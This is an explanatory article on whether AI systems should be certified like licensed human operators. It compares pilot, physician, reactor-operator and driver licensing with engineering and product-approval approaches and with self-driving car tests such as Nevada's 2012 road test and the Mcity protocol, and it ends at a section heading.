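# Licensing-style certification of AI system capabilities

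## What an operator's licence certifies

Under occupational licensing, a public authority forbids people to do certain work until they have shown that they can do it competently. Governments license airline pilots, reactor operators, physicians, drivers and many other workers. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025) cites estimates of more than 1,100 licensed professions in the United States, covering about 30% of workers. Software can now do some of this work, and there are proposals to test and license AI systems, including clinical AI, in much the same way. Judging those proposals requires knowing what a licence establishes about a person, and how much of that comes from the test.

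A licence is permission from an authority to do specified work under specified conditions. The authority grants it on evidence of competence and can withdraw it. Most licences have five parts: an entry test, a period of supervised practice, a scope of practice (the tasks, settings and degree of independence that the licence allows), renewal, and discipline. Pilots, reactor operators, physicians and drivers all face some version of each part, but the balance among the parts varies widely.

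### Entry tests

Physicians sit the longest examination. Every US state requires a practising physician to hold a medical licence, as Garvey (2026) notes in *Medical licensing requirements*, and the state boards that issue it rely on a shared exam, the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), the exam has three "Steps", which take four days and contain about a thousand multiple-choice questions in total. Step 1 covers basic science. Step 2 covers the clinical knowledge a doctor needs to treat patients under supervision, and Step 3 covers what a doctor needs to treat them unsupervised. Step 3 also includes 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient.

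Pilots and reactor operators have to demonstrate their skills as well as answer questions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactor operators, uses a written exam and an operating test. *Implementation* (2026), in the US government's online text of its regulations (the eCFR), requires the NRC to prepare both by a published standard. An airline captain needs an airline transport pilot certificate, which involves a practical test, and the eCFR also requires 1,000 hours as a co-pilot in airline service or comparable experience elsewhere. A driver takes a short theory test and a driving test with an examiner, which usually lasts less than an hour.

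Passing a licensing exam supports only the inference that a candidate has reached minimum competence, so somebody has to decide where that minimum lies. Margolis and colleagues write that scores on these exams are "not designed to predict successful performance on the job", or to rank the people who pass.

### Setting the pass mark

Licensing bodies most often use some version of the Angoff method. A panel of practitioners goes through the test question by question. For each one, every panellist pictures candidates who are only just competent and estimates what proportion of them would answer correctly. Adding up one panellist's estimates gives the score that panellist expects from a borderline candidate, and averaging over the panel gives the pass mark. With J panellists, and p_ij as panellist j's estimate for question i:

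pass mark = (1/J) × Σ_j Σ_i p_ij

A panellist who gives the three questions on a test 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 expects the borderline candidate to score 2 out of 3.

Panellists who qualified long ago can forget how little a beginner knows and set the mark too high, while others underestimate how hard candidates prepare and set it too low. Some programmes therefore add the Hofstee method, in which panellists state the lowest and highest failure rates and pass marks they would accept. They can then compare their Angoff result with those limits and adjust it.

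Setting a pass mark involves judgement, as a recent change to Step 2 shows. In June 2025 the USMLE's management committee raised the pass mark from 214 to 218 on the exam's three-digit scale. According to USMLE's *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025), the committee weighed recommendations from outside panels of physicians and educators, surveys of groups such as residency directors and examinees, trends in scores, and the precision of the scores. It reviews each Step every three to four years. The exam has no quota of passes, and a candidate typically needs to answer about 60% of the questions correctly.

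The panel sets the pass mark at 60%, which may look low for someone about to treat patients, because it assumes the candidate has spent years in medical school. Much of its trust in that candidate rests on things the exam doesn't test. Accepting the same 60% from a different kind of candidate would need a separate justification.

### Supervised practice and scope

New physicians spend their first years in a residency, a period of hospital training. Most state boards issue a permit for it that covers only supervised work within the residency programme, according to *About Physician Licensure* by the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). Some jurisdictions require two or three years of residency before they grant a full licence. The full licence is broad because it doesn't name a specialty. Specialty bodies issue a separate, voluntary credential called board certification, which requires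 three to seven years of residency, according to FSMB's *Licensure of International Medical Graduates (IMGs)* (2026). Insurers and employers may require board certification even where the law doesn't.

Airline rules, by contrast, define the scope in detail. eCFR's *Type rating requirements, additional training, and authorization requirements* (2026) requires a pilot to hold a type rating, a qualification for that type of aircraft, to command any large or jet aircraft. A pilot in initial training for jets then flies 25 hours supervised by a check pilot, and an inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) observes a new captain on at least one leg. Captains and co-pilots must each log 100 hours on the type within 120 days. Until a co-pilot has 100 hours, the captain must make the takeoffs and landings in a crosswind above 15 knots or on a snowy runway, unless the captain is a check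 pilot.

Reactor operators' licences have the narrowest scope. Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* (2026), the licence covers one plant and only the controls it names, and it expires when the operator leaves that employer. A driver practises on a learner's permit, then gets a licence that covers a class of vehicle and usually allows driving on any public road in any weather.

### Renewal and re-testing

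The intervals below for pilots and reactor operators come from the federal rules and, for reactor exams, the NRC inspection manual. Those for physicians come from the USMLE bulletin and FSMB's *Continuing Medical Education* (2026).

| Licence holder | Tests after the first licence | Practice or study in between |
|---|---|---|
| Airline captain | Proficiency check every 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course every 6; line check every 12 months | Three takeoffs and landings every 90 days |
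| Other airline pilots | Proficiency check or a simulated-flight course every 24 months; a check or simulator course every 12 | Three takeoffs and landings every 90 days |
| Reactor operator | Operating test every calendar year; written exam every two years; licence expires after six years | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Physician | No repeat of the licensing exam in the ordinary course | At least 15 hours of continuing education a year under 63 of 67 boards |
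| Driver | Seldom a second road test | None |

Many airlines train under an alternative that the FAA approves, the Advanced Qualification Program, which has its own schedule.

A captain takes two different checks each year. In the proficiency check, the pilot flies a set list of manoeuvres, often in a simulator, in front of a check pilot or the FAA. The line check is an ordinary flight over a typical route. Reactor operators likewise rehearse events that most will never meet, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and their training must also keep them up to date with changes to the plant's design and procedures. The nuclear scheme therefore guards against operators forgetting what they know and against their knowledge going out of date. An operator who has missed the quarterly minimum of shifts must work 40 hours under direction, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning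 to licensed duty.

Doctors renew their licences mostly by attending courses. Colorado, for instance, requires 30 hours every two years and may audit up to 5% of renewals. A doctor who has passed a Step of the US medical licensing exam may not retake it except to meet certain time limits. Some specialty boards do keep testing the doctors they certify, now partly through questions that doctors answer at home throughout the year, but board certification is voluntary. Drivers typically renew with a fee, a photograph and perhaps an eyesight check.

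### Discipline

Sanctions start before a licence is issued. The USMLE programme can cancel a suspicious score, bar a candidate who cheats from future exams and put a permanent note on the transcript that medical boards see. A pilot who fails a proficiency check, and cannot correct the failure with extra training during it, may not fly for the airline until passing one. Reactor operators must report a felony conviction to the NRC within 30 days, and the NRC considers past violations when deciding on renewal. Under separate nuclear rules in the eCFR, the plant must take operators who fail the two-yearly exam off duty until they have retrained and passed. Drivers are kept to standard mainly by fines, penalty points and disqualification, whereas pilots are re-tested.

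### What the rules assume about people

These rules were written for people, so they could leave a lot unstated, including the assumption that an operator has a body. Reactor operators have a medical examination every two years and may not drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area. Pilots of high-altitude aircraft learn the symptoms of oxygen shortage and how long a person stays conscious without a supply. A human operator also can be in only one place at a time and cannot be copied, so the operator who passed the test is the one who works the shift.

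Medical licensing relies most heavily on schooling. Only students and graduates of recognised medical schools may sit Step 1, so the boards can use a thousand questions to check education that candidates have already received. Aviation licensing places similar weight on logged flight hours.

All four regimes depend on fear of sanction, since the examiner is rarely present. A doctor or pilot who loses a licence loses an income and the use of years of training. Pilots and drivers are also careful because they don't want to crash.

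Re-test intervals are based on a guess about how fast skill changes. Under airline rules, three months without a landing is too long. Medical rules require doctors to refresh their knowledge, and driving rules are mostly written as if the skill lasts for decades. None of these rules is designed for a holder whose abilities change noticeably from one day to the next.

Every test samples only part of what a licence covers, so examiners rely on human skills tending to occur together. A road examiner who watches someone merge and park on a dry morning infers that the same person can cope with rain at night. For people that inference is usually reasonable, because both tasks depend on the same eyesight, attention and judgement. Much of the argument over licensing AI is about whether a test can support a similar inference about software.

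### Other permissions that go by similar names

A competence licence differs from product approval, which is a finding that a design meets set requirements, though the two are easily confused. An airline flight involves both. The FAA issues a type certificate for the aircraft's design, which the manufacturer answers for with evidence from engineering and testing. The pilot's type rating, which permits them to fly the aircraft, is based on how they flew in front of an examiner.

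A government may also control whether a developer can release a model. A release permit determines who may have the model, but it doesn't show that the model can read an X-ray or renew a prescription.

An operator's licence certifies the human who uses the machine. Pilots who want to fly with night vision goggles, for example, need ground and flight training and a logbook endorsement from an instructor. A rule that doctors must train before using an AI tool would work the same way. The doctor would still hold the licence, and the authority would not have certified how well the tool performs on its own.

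### What there would be to license

Most of these AI systems are built on language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time, each piece depending on the text so far. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the developer adjusts by training the model on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback. Fine-tuning changes those parameters by training an existing model further on additional data. A hospital group might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters.

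Much else in a system can change while the model's parameters stay the same. A system prompt is a block of instructions that the company behind a product places ahead of the user's messages. It might tell the model to discuss only medication and to refer chest pain to a nurse. A tool is other software that the model can call on, such as a web search or a patient-record database. The model writes a request, and the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model is working from. An agent is a model that repeats this process in a loop, choosing each step based on the result of the last, often for a long time without a person stepping in.

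One model can be used in many products. The developer typically keeps the model on its own computers and sells access to it, and each customer adds a prompt, some tools and an interface. A pharmacy's refill assistant and a law firm's search service could be running on identical parameters. Some developers publish the parameters instead, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune the model.

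The behaviour of the pharmacy's assistant therefore depends on its whole configuration: the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the settings, the computing budget and the surrounding software. An authority that wanted to license the assistant would have to decide whether to license the model, which the law firm also uses, or only the pharmacy's configuration of it.

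## The case for licensing AI systems as operators, and for treating them as products

Suppose an authority decides to license the pharmacy's refill assistant in its full configuration. It sets an exam on refill requests, and the assistant passes. Before the authority can rely on that pass as it would on a pharmacist's, five premises have to hold:

1. The test samples the work well enough.
2. A pass predicts performance on work that the test did not include.
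3. The system in use is the system that the authority tested.
4. Re-testing catches any change in time.
5. The authority can limit, supervise and withdraw the licence, and someone answers for what the system does.

### What goes wrong if a premise is false

An exam that leaves out part of the job gives no evidence about that part. If every question on the refill exam concerned a patient taking a single drug, the authority would learn nothing about how the assistant handles patients who take nine, or someone who mentions chest pain while asking for a repeat prescription. Better sampling reduces this problem, but no exam can contain every request that will arrive, so the authority also needs premise 2. That premise fails if the assistant's success depended on how the examiners worded the cases and patients word things differently, in which case the exam score would be misleading about how well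 the assistant does the job.

Premise 3 fails when the pharmacy rewrites the system prompt or the developer replaces the model, because the exam result then applies to a configuration no longer in use. The usual remedy is re-testing, but the re-test must come soon enough and be sensitive enough to catch new faults. If the system is tested every January, a fault that appears in February can affect eleven months of prescriptions. A re-test of a thousand cases has only about a 2% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one case in fifty thousand.

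Some faults will get past every test, which is why premise 5 matters. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes one. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over. Its software didn't detect that she was pinned underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's crash report left out the dragging. California regulators suspended the company's permit, the chief executive resigned, and General Motors eventually shut Cruise down. The sanction fell on the company because the car had no driver to punish. It worked in the end, although regulators had relied on the same company to tell them what the car had done.

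Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. Step 2 of the medical licensing exam doesn't have to prove very much about a new doctor, because residents work under supervision. Similarly, an authority might accept a less thorough exam for an AI assistant that handles prescription refills if a pharmacist checks every refill. But a re-test that uncovers a fault is useless if nobody has the power to take the system out of service.

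### The Institute for Defense Analyses design

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes what a licence for machines might require. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the US government, produced it for the Air Force Research Laboratory, with drones and other military systems in mind. The systems it covers choose their own actions, and some keep learning after they enter service. Tate, Grier and colleagues argue that ordinary testing can't cover such a system because it will meet too many different situations and, if it learns, may later respond differently to the same input.

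Their analogy is the driver's licence, which limits what a person may drive and can depend on the applicant's age, a driving course and past record as well as a road test. An authority would likewise license a particular system for specified missions in specified environments, operated in a specified way.

The design starts from dependability claims, each of which states one thing that the system must do or avoid and the conditions in which that must hold. "The system will not crash into obstacles" is an example, and it depends on lower-level claims, such as that the system can detect man-made structures during flight. For each claim, the developer assembles a dependability case, which consists of the claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence supports it. The authority certifies the cases one at a time and bases the licence on the whole collection. For the refill assistant,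 a top-level claim might be that it never renews a drug the prescriber has stopped. This would depend on lower-level claims that the assistant reads the current medication list and recognises a stop order.

Testers then need a way to tell whether behaviour satisfies a claim. Tate and colleagues call this a normative oracle, and they divide it into three parts:

- the "answer key", a standard that separates desirable behaviour from undesirable behaviour;
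- the "grader", a method for comparing what the system did with that standard;
- the "score", a way of describing the result, which may be a simple pass or fail or a matter of degree.

A written exam has all three parts, but an oracle can also grade things that a written exam can't. One oracle might check that the voltage on a circuit stays within bounds, another that air speed stays within 3% of its target, and another how well a human and a machine share a task. An oracle can be software or the opinion of a human expert. Grading also doesn't require knowing the best answer in advance. For example, it is easy to see that a vehicle has got stuck on rough ground, even though choosing a good path across it is hard.

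Grading by outcome suits tasks that have many acceptable answers, as refill requests often do. But someone first has to list every outcome that counts as bad, and the grader will pass a system that causes a kind of harm the list omits. The IDA team concedes that developers' requirements are seldom complete, unambiguous and testable enough for software to generate oracles from them.

### Limits, monitoring and re-licensing

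A licence in this design can cover a narrow range of conditions at first and expand later. The IDA team imagine a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off course and make its estimates of its own speed less accurate, so it is most likely to hit something when it flies in strong wind near trees, buildings or power lines. The authority would license it first for light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would add either stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both at once, and a general licence would come last.

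The drone can go into service as soon as the restricted version is useful to someone, and its flights then provide evidence for a wider licence. The restriction also makes premises 1 and 2 easier to satisfy, since a test only has to represent calm days over flat ground. However, someone must be able to check whether the system is within its limits. An operator can measure wind speed before take-off, but a limit such as "straightforward refill requests only" is harder to enforce, because recognising which requests are straightforward is part of the skill being tested.

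Run-time monitoring continues to compare the system with the standard once it is in service. Developers can build some oracles into the system so that it detects and corrects its own errors, but the corrected system then needs a new outside check. On the Boeing 787, developers built a test for misaligned transponder data into an error-handling routine. They set no standard for the routine and didn't monitor it in testing, so they didn't know how often the data went wrong or how long the system took to recover.

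A system that learns must also pass regression tests (repeats of earlier tests to check that its performance hasn't worsened) before the authority licenses its new configuration. The tests might take place at fixed intervals, after particular events, or both. Monitoring could trigger a "recall" of the unit if it shows the system's decisions moving away from the standard. If the new licence is narrower than the old one, the operator may be able to reset the system to its original state, which an airline cannot do with a pilot.

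Upgrades trigger re-licensing too, even for a system that doesn't learn. The IDA team describe a similar "double effort" when requirements change during development, because engineers have to make the change and then re-establish the case for the licence. This may be tolerable for a drone with occasional upgrades, but it would be a greater burden for software whose developer revises it every few weeks.

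### How much of the evidence comes from a test

Besides test performance, the IDA team's list of evidence includes mathematical proof that parts of the software behave as specified, comparisons of actual and predicted behaviour, earlier certification of related claims, and the system's record in similar conditions. The team adds that the developer's track record might also count. Testing requires a simulated environment where engineers can run the real software one module at a time, with stand-ins for parts they have not yet built.

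*Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* (Tate, 2019) goes further and asks testers to assess how the system reached its decision. If a vehicle hits a tree, testers should be able to tell whether it failed to detect the tree, failed to classify it as a tree, treated trees as passable, planned the wrong path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. A system that behaves well for the right reasons is more likely to behave well in situations nobody tested, which is what premise 2 requires. Examiners can mostly skip this step with people because they already know roughly why a driver brakes for a tree.

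In an appendix to a companion volume from Tate and colleagues, James Edmonson and Sagar Chaki argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence for life-critical decisions. The appendix covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software. Model checking, for instance, searches every state that a model of the program can reach to see whether any breaks a stated rule. This is a far stronger check than testing a sample of states, but some programs have too many states to search in a reasonable time, and someone must first write the rule in precise logical terms.

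Statistical model checking is less demanding. Engineers simulate the system many times, record each run as a success or a failure, and estimate the probability of failure from the results. It works on anything they can simulate, but rare failures make it expensive. If the true failure probability is p, and engineers want an estimate with a relative error of about r (one standard deviation), the number of runs they need is roughly

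n ≈ 1 / (p × r²)

Estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in a million runs, with a relative error of 10%, takes 100 million runs. Software can complete that many, which no human candidate could, so in this respect a machine is easier to examine than a person. The estimate still holds only for the simulated conditions. If the simulator never produces a confused patient, the runs don't test how the system handles one.

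The design was as much a research programme as a procedure. Tate and colleagues wrote that existing methods were not sufficient for fielding autonomous systems that can learn. They lacked a good theory for combining licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system, and they noted that the oracles and simulators would themselves contain errors and need testing. They had shown how much work an operator's licence requires when the authority can't assume that the applicant is a person.

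### Other reasons for an operator's licence

Mary Cummings, an engineer who directed the Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke University, has proposed adapting human licensing exams to autonomous systems. Duke Today (2018) reported her concern that driverless cars' computer systems were not being tested enough. She told congressional staff that the cars' sensors, cameras and radars could not yet reliably identify others on the road, and that stickers on a stop sign might lead a car to treat it as a speed limit sign. Licensing offices check human drivers' eyesight, and an exam for driverless cars could similarly check their perception, including with altered signs. This argument supports having some test, but doesn't require the test to carry the same weight as it does for a person.

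Costello's argument in the dissertation *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* begins with a gap in the rules for naval aircraft. When naval officials clear an aircraft to fly, Costello explains, they certify that it is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot. Engineers supply the evidence for that clearance, but qualifying the pilot is largely a matter of trust, because a commanding officer decides whether to rely on that person's judgement when something abnormal happens. Without the pilot, the clearance no longer covers the decisions that the pilot used to make, and there was no method for certifying a machine to make them.

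Costello's answer was to break a pilot's task into basic requirements, specify the limits on what the aircraft may do on its own, and give developers a protocol for keeping it inside those limits. In flight tests that Costello then analysed, an autonomous system completed a pilot's task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This is direct evidence against premise 2 for this one system, since its good results in the planned tests did not carry over. Costello also modelled what happens as an aircraft's sensors degrade, and proposed an objective measure of when they no longer give enough information for sound decisions. A licence could use such a measure as a cut-off.

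Huan Xu, who supervised the dissertation, concludes that certification has to include atypical conditions. She expects it to move away from written tests, supervised hours and peer judgement, and towards taking an algorithmic system apart and testing the pieces. That approach is closer to engineering than to the pilot's licence this line of work started with.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, raises the same difficulty in *A driver test for self driving cars* (2016). He argues that even a gruelling, hour-long road test does not replace the requirement that a driver be 16. Age is a rough sign of maturity, and he asks supporters of a driver test what feature of the vehicle, its design team or its development would show equivalent maturity. The IDA framework's evidence about how developers built the system and how it has performed in service partly addresses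 this question. Koopman would prefer to certify these vehicles by engineering methods from the start.

Another reason for licensing is that the public already understands it. *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) proposes that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists do. This approach has been tried in Germany. The Technical University of Munich's *Autonomous Driver Licence* (2025) offered a "symbolic" licence for cars at a motor show, and AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) covered a trial exam for robotaxis in Berlin.

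Trust is useful to a regulator because people may refuse to use a safe system they don't trust. But people trust driving exams because of their record with human drivers, who tend to have the other skills they need if they have the ones tested. If an exam predicts less about a machine, people who see the car pass may trust it too much. The Munich licence gave no legal permission by itself, and cars in the scheme still needed road approval and a safety driver.

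### The case for treating AI as a product

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes the opposite approach. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) includes "Avoid Personification" among its principles for AI in aircraft. Under this principle, developers and regulators should treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". In the FAA's terms, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, found no real surprises in the roadmap and described a growing industry consensus that AI is a tool.

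Part of the FAA's reasoning is that when automation takes over a task from a pilot, responsibility for that task moves to the system's designer. Calling the AI a crew member makes it unclear who must answer for a failure, and the AI itself can't be held responsible. The FAA therefore holds the designer and the maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

The other part of the objection is that software malfunctions in quite different ways from people. Pilots need to understand how their automation works and how it malfunctions, and a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to make a colleague's mistakes. The objection also applies to the exam, because examiners of human pilots choose manoeuvres that human pilots tend to get wrong, and software may fail on different ones.

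The FAA holds a person or company responsible, as Premise 5 requires, but the IDA framework does not. Tate and colleagues describe who would grant a licence and on what evidence, but they don't say who is responsible when a licensed system causes harm. The two approaches are compatible, because an authority could give the company that runs a specified system a licence for it and hold that company responsible. Tate suggests instead licensing particular combinations of human and machine that have worked together dependably.

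Advocates of licensing have a stronger reply about what product approval can cover. Tate and colleagues describe approving an ordinary machine as gaining assurance that it will faithfully execute commands. An autonomous system also has to command itself, so somebody must assess its decisions. London and Danks, in *Regulating Autonomous Systems*, make a similar point about cars. With cruise control, the driver judges whether the road and traffic are suitable. An autonomous vehicle takes over that judgement, and engineers build it for situations they can't specify in advance, so they can't meet a product standard that requires a complete list of operating conditions.

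The FAA acknowledges that its existing methods don't fit AI well. Aircraft designers normally start with requirements for the whole aircraft, then derive requirements for each system and, from those, for each component. An inspector can therefore trace a line of software back to the reason for it. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can trace its thousands of numerical weights (billions in a large language model) back to requirements in this way. Another standard step in aircraft safety analysis is to list the ways a system could fail, which engineers may be unable to do for a neural network. The FAA suggests that extensive stress testing might partly make up for these problems. If it does, product approval of AI will depend on sampling behaviour, and premises 1 and 2 will apply to it as much as to a licence.

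The two views move even closer together when AI systems change over time. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance, which takes time and so limits how often the developer can update it. Nobody can assess every version of a learning system, so the FAA says these systems may need active monitoring or "recurrent certification". Pilots already undergo recurrent checks, and the IDA team proposed much the same for machines.

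London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, place autonomous vehicles in both categories, since they would need approval both as vehicles and as drivers. They propose approval in stages, as with new drugs, which go through small trials before wide release. Starting the drone in light winds over flat ground follows the same logic.

### How high to set the bar

The choice of category still affects the standard a system must meet. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares the failure rates behind several industries' safety standards. In aviation, they range from about one failure per thousand hours for low-risk software to one per billion hours (more than 100,000 years) for the most critical. Lohn presents these as rough guides, and some of the standards warn that nobody can calculate the probability of a software error the way they can for a worn part.

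No pilot could demonstrate that level of reliability, and no licensing rule requires it. As Lohn points out, industries have spent a century designing critical systems and their certification procedures to allow for human error. A copilot can catch a captain's mistake, and a pharmacist can query a doctor's prescription. A developer might therefore prefer an operator's licence because it requires less reliability. That lower standard is justified only if the checks on human operators remain in place and catch the software's mistakes as well as they catch human ones.

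### Many operators or one design

Lohn calls licensing AI as an operator a promising direction for research but not a near-term solution, mainly because human operators differ from one another more than copies of one AI design do. Variety among human operators gives some assurance that a whole fleet won't fail in the same way at the same time, but it also makes testing every operator in depth too slow and expensive. Copies of one AI design are more likely to fail together, but they are also more practical to test in depth.

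If 1% of pharmacists would miss an unusual drug interaction, and they err independently, about 100 of 10,000 pharmacies will miss it. The number will rarely be far from that, since the standard deviation is about 10. If all 10,000 pharmacies instead use the same assistant, and there is a 1% chance that its design has this blind spot, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000, and the standard deviation rises to about 1,000.

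Real cases fall between these extremes. Pharmacists learn from the same textbooks and share some blind spots. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so copies of the same assistant may answer the same question differently. But the copies have the same tendencies, so a patient can't avoid a bad one by going to another pharmacy that uses the same assistant.

Shared failure also changes what a pass mark means. Doctors who passed their licensing exam with about 60% correct will have missed different questions, so a hospital with many doctors probably has someone who knows what the others don't. An assistant that passed with 60% would tend to miss the same questions in every pharmacy that used it. An authority that licenses a single design for wide use therefore has grounds to require a higher mark from it than from people, and to check which questions it missed as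 well as how many.

A demanding exam is also more practical for an AI assistant, because every pharmacy with the same configuration would benefit from the result. Together, 10,000 candidates for the four-day medical exam spend 40,000 days on it, and an authority could devote that much testing to one assistant. Developers can also correct a fault once and send the correction everywhere, whereas each pharmacist has to learn about a fault separately.

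Withdrawing a licence becomes harder, however. Suspending one pharmacist leaves one pharmacy short of staff, whereas suspending the assistant would stop automated refills at all 10,000 pharmacies on the same day. An authority might hesitate to do that over a fault that had so far harmed only a few patients. It could require pharmacies to keep enough staff to manage without the assistant, or spread the pharmacies across two or three unrelated designs. Several designs would restore some of the protection that human variety provides, but the authority would have to divide its testing among them.

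## Practical tests: what a driving test can show about a self-driving car

Nevada officials gave a self-driving car a road test in 2012, years before robotaxis carried paying passengers. Researchers have since designed much harder tests, and self-driving fleets have driven enough miles to show how much a test leaves unknown. This experience is mainly relevant to premise 1, that the test samples the work well enough.

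### Nevada's road test

On 1 May 2012 a Toyota Prius fitted with Google's self-driving system took a 22 km test in Las Vegas. Harris, in *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*, reconstructed the drive from the state's log and emails. The two examiners in the back were Bruce Breslow, who ran Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles, and Nancy Wojcik, who was in charge of its testing and licensing. Chris Urmson of Google sat in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong.

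Google chose a route in an area it had already mapped, and the department agreed to it. The company also set limits on the conditions, telling the department that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog and that a human took over at railway crossings without signals. It described roundabouts as particularly challenging, and the test included none. Breslow wrote to colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant over a roundabout if the applicant said its vehicle couldn't yet manage one.

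For each situation, the examiners recorded whether the car drove itself, needed some help, or handed control to Urmson. The car did well in ordinary traffic. It stopped for pedestrians, merged onto a freeway and dealt safely with a cyclist who weaved in front of it, though Breslow found it perhaps overly cautious at some lights. It had more trouble with roadworks. At a partly blocked road, it switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes and then braked to a halt, and Urmson had to drive. Wojcik also noted that the car needed help with some turns, but did not record what had happened. Google's engineers took control twice in all.

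The car, a Prius, passed its driving test. After another drive in Carson City, a committee approved the country's first licence for testing self-driving vehicles, and the car got number plate AU-001.

A human candidate would normally fail if someone else had to take the wheel. A lower standard is easier to defend for a testing permit, since Google's staff would still be on board, much as a learner drives with an adult. Letting the applicant choose the conditions is also reasonable if the licence covers only those conditions. The weak point was how Nevada dealt with what the route left out. The state relied on Google's written assurances that its cars had coped with rain in California and could handle roundabouts safely, instead of testing them on either.

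### Skills that human exams leave out

Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, argued that self-driving cars should have to pass a licensing test because manufacturers' sensors, maps and software differ, so performance on the road will differ too, as it does among people. But they thought the human test would be inadequate. No US state checks whether a driver can recognise a downed power line or a flooded road, presumably because everyone can. Computer vision was bad at recognising such hazards in 2015. It has improved greatly since, but an exam written for people still omits whatever people find easy.

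Sivak and Schoettle also asked whether a car should have to obey traffic law to pass the test, or sometimes break it. Joining a freeway at the speed limit can be dangerous when other traffic is moving much faster, and some developers had begun programming their cars to cut corners and edge into intersections as people do. A human examiner can overlook a small infraction that made sense, but someone writing fixed scoring rules for a machine has to decide in advance which infractions to allow.

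They were more sceptical about graduated licensing, under which young drivers must spend time in easy conditions before they may drive at night or alone. The scheme is based on the idea that easy driving prepares people for hard driving. A self-driving car, they argued, either has the hardware and software for night driving or it doesn't, and practice in daylight won't add a missing sensor. This argument is convincing for sensors. It is less convincing for skills needed both day and night, such as predicting what another driver will do, because software can learn those from data collected in daylight.

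Easy driving also produces evidence even when it isn't useful practice, which is why the Institute for Defense Analyses would widen its drone's licence in steps. Sivak and Schoettle would similarly accept a restricted licence. If a manufacturer trusts its car everywhere except at night and in snow, the car could take a test for the remaining conditions and get a provisional licence. It would get a full licence once the manufacturer had upgraded it and it had passed an unrestricted test.

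### The Mcity licensing test

The most developed proposal comes from Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan where companies and government agencies test self-driving vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan et al., 2025) describes a two-part protocol. The Driver Licensing Test puts a car in set situations and checks how it reacts. The Driving Intelligence Test estimates how often the car would crash over whole trips in realistic traffic. Neither test requires access to the car's software.

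In The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*, Henry Liu, who leads the work, and Greg McGuire, Mcity's managing director, estimate that the full licensing test involves roughly 50 tests and hundreds of driving scenarios. The published trial used 14 scenarios, which together correspond to 71.5% of crashes on urban roads.

The researchers built the scenario in which another vehicle cuts in from 11,701 real cut-ins in recorded driving data. Each test case combines a relative speed and a distance. For each case, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared that with how hard human drivers brake. They discarded cases that need almost no braking and cases where nobody could avoid the crash. They spread the test cases over the remaining range, with more at the difficult end, where the car must brake harder than 99% of the human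 drivers did.

The car attempts each case three times, and a single collision in any attempt fails the case, the scenario it belongs to, and the whole test. An earlier protocol from Mcity (2020) allowed different manufacturers' cars to face different cases, as long as each car got the same number at each level of difficulty. Varying the cases would make it harder for a developer to tune a car to the test.

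Liu and colleagues tried the test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. It passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. Some of the results look odd side by side:

| Situation | Cases | Cases without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 50 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 7 |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 40 |
| Another vehicle merges into the roundabout | 74 | 19 |
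| Car turns left | 53 | 53 |
| Another vehicle turns left while the car goes straight | 57 | 36 |

An examiner who saw a person stop for 50 pedestrians at crosswalks would assume that the person also stops for people crossing elsewhere. For the self-driving program Autoware, stopping at crosswalks is a poor guide to stopping elsewhere. In one of the easier cases, the pedestrian started 14.7 metres away, but the program did not brake until it was very close, and then it braked too gently. An exam for a machine therefore needs many more items than an exam for a person.

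Autoware is not as good as the best commercial systems. Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving on Mcity's physical track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five from each of two scenarios that Autoware had failed. Liu and McGuire say they have run the licensing test on a range of commercial systems and found several deficiencies in their behaviour, but they don't name the systems or give scores.

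The 71.5% is a share of crashes on roads full of human drivers. A self-driving car might avoid most of these and still crash in ways that people rarely do, which a list of scenarios based on human crashes won't include.

### How to make rare dangers common

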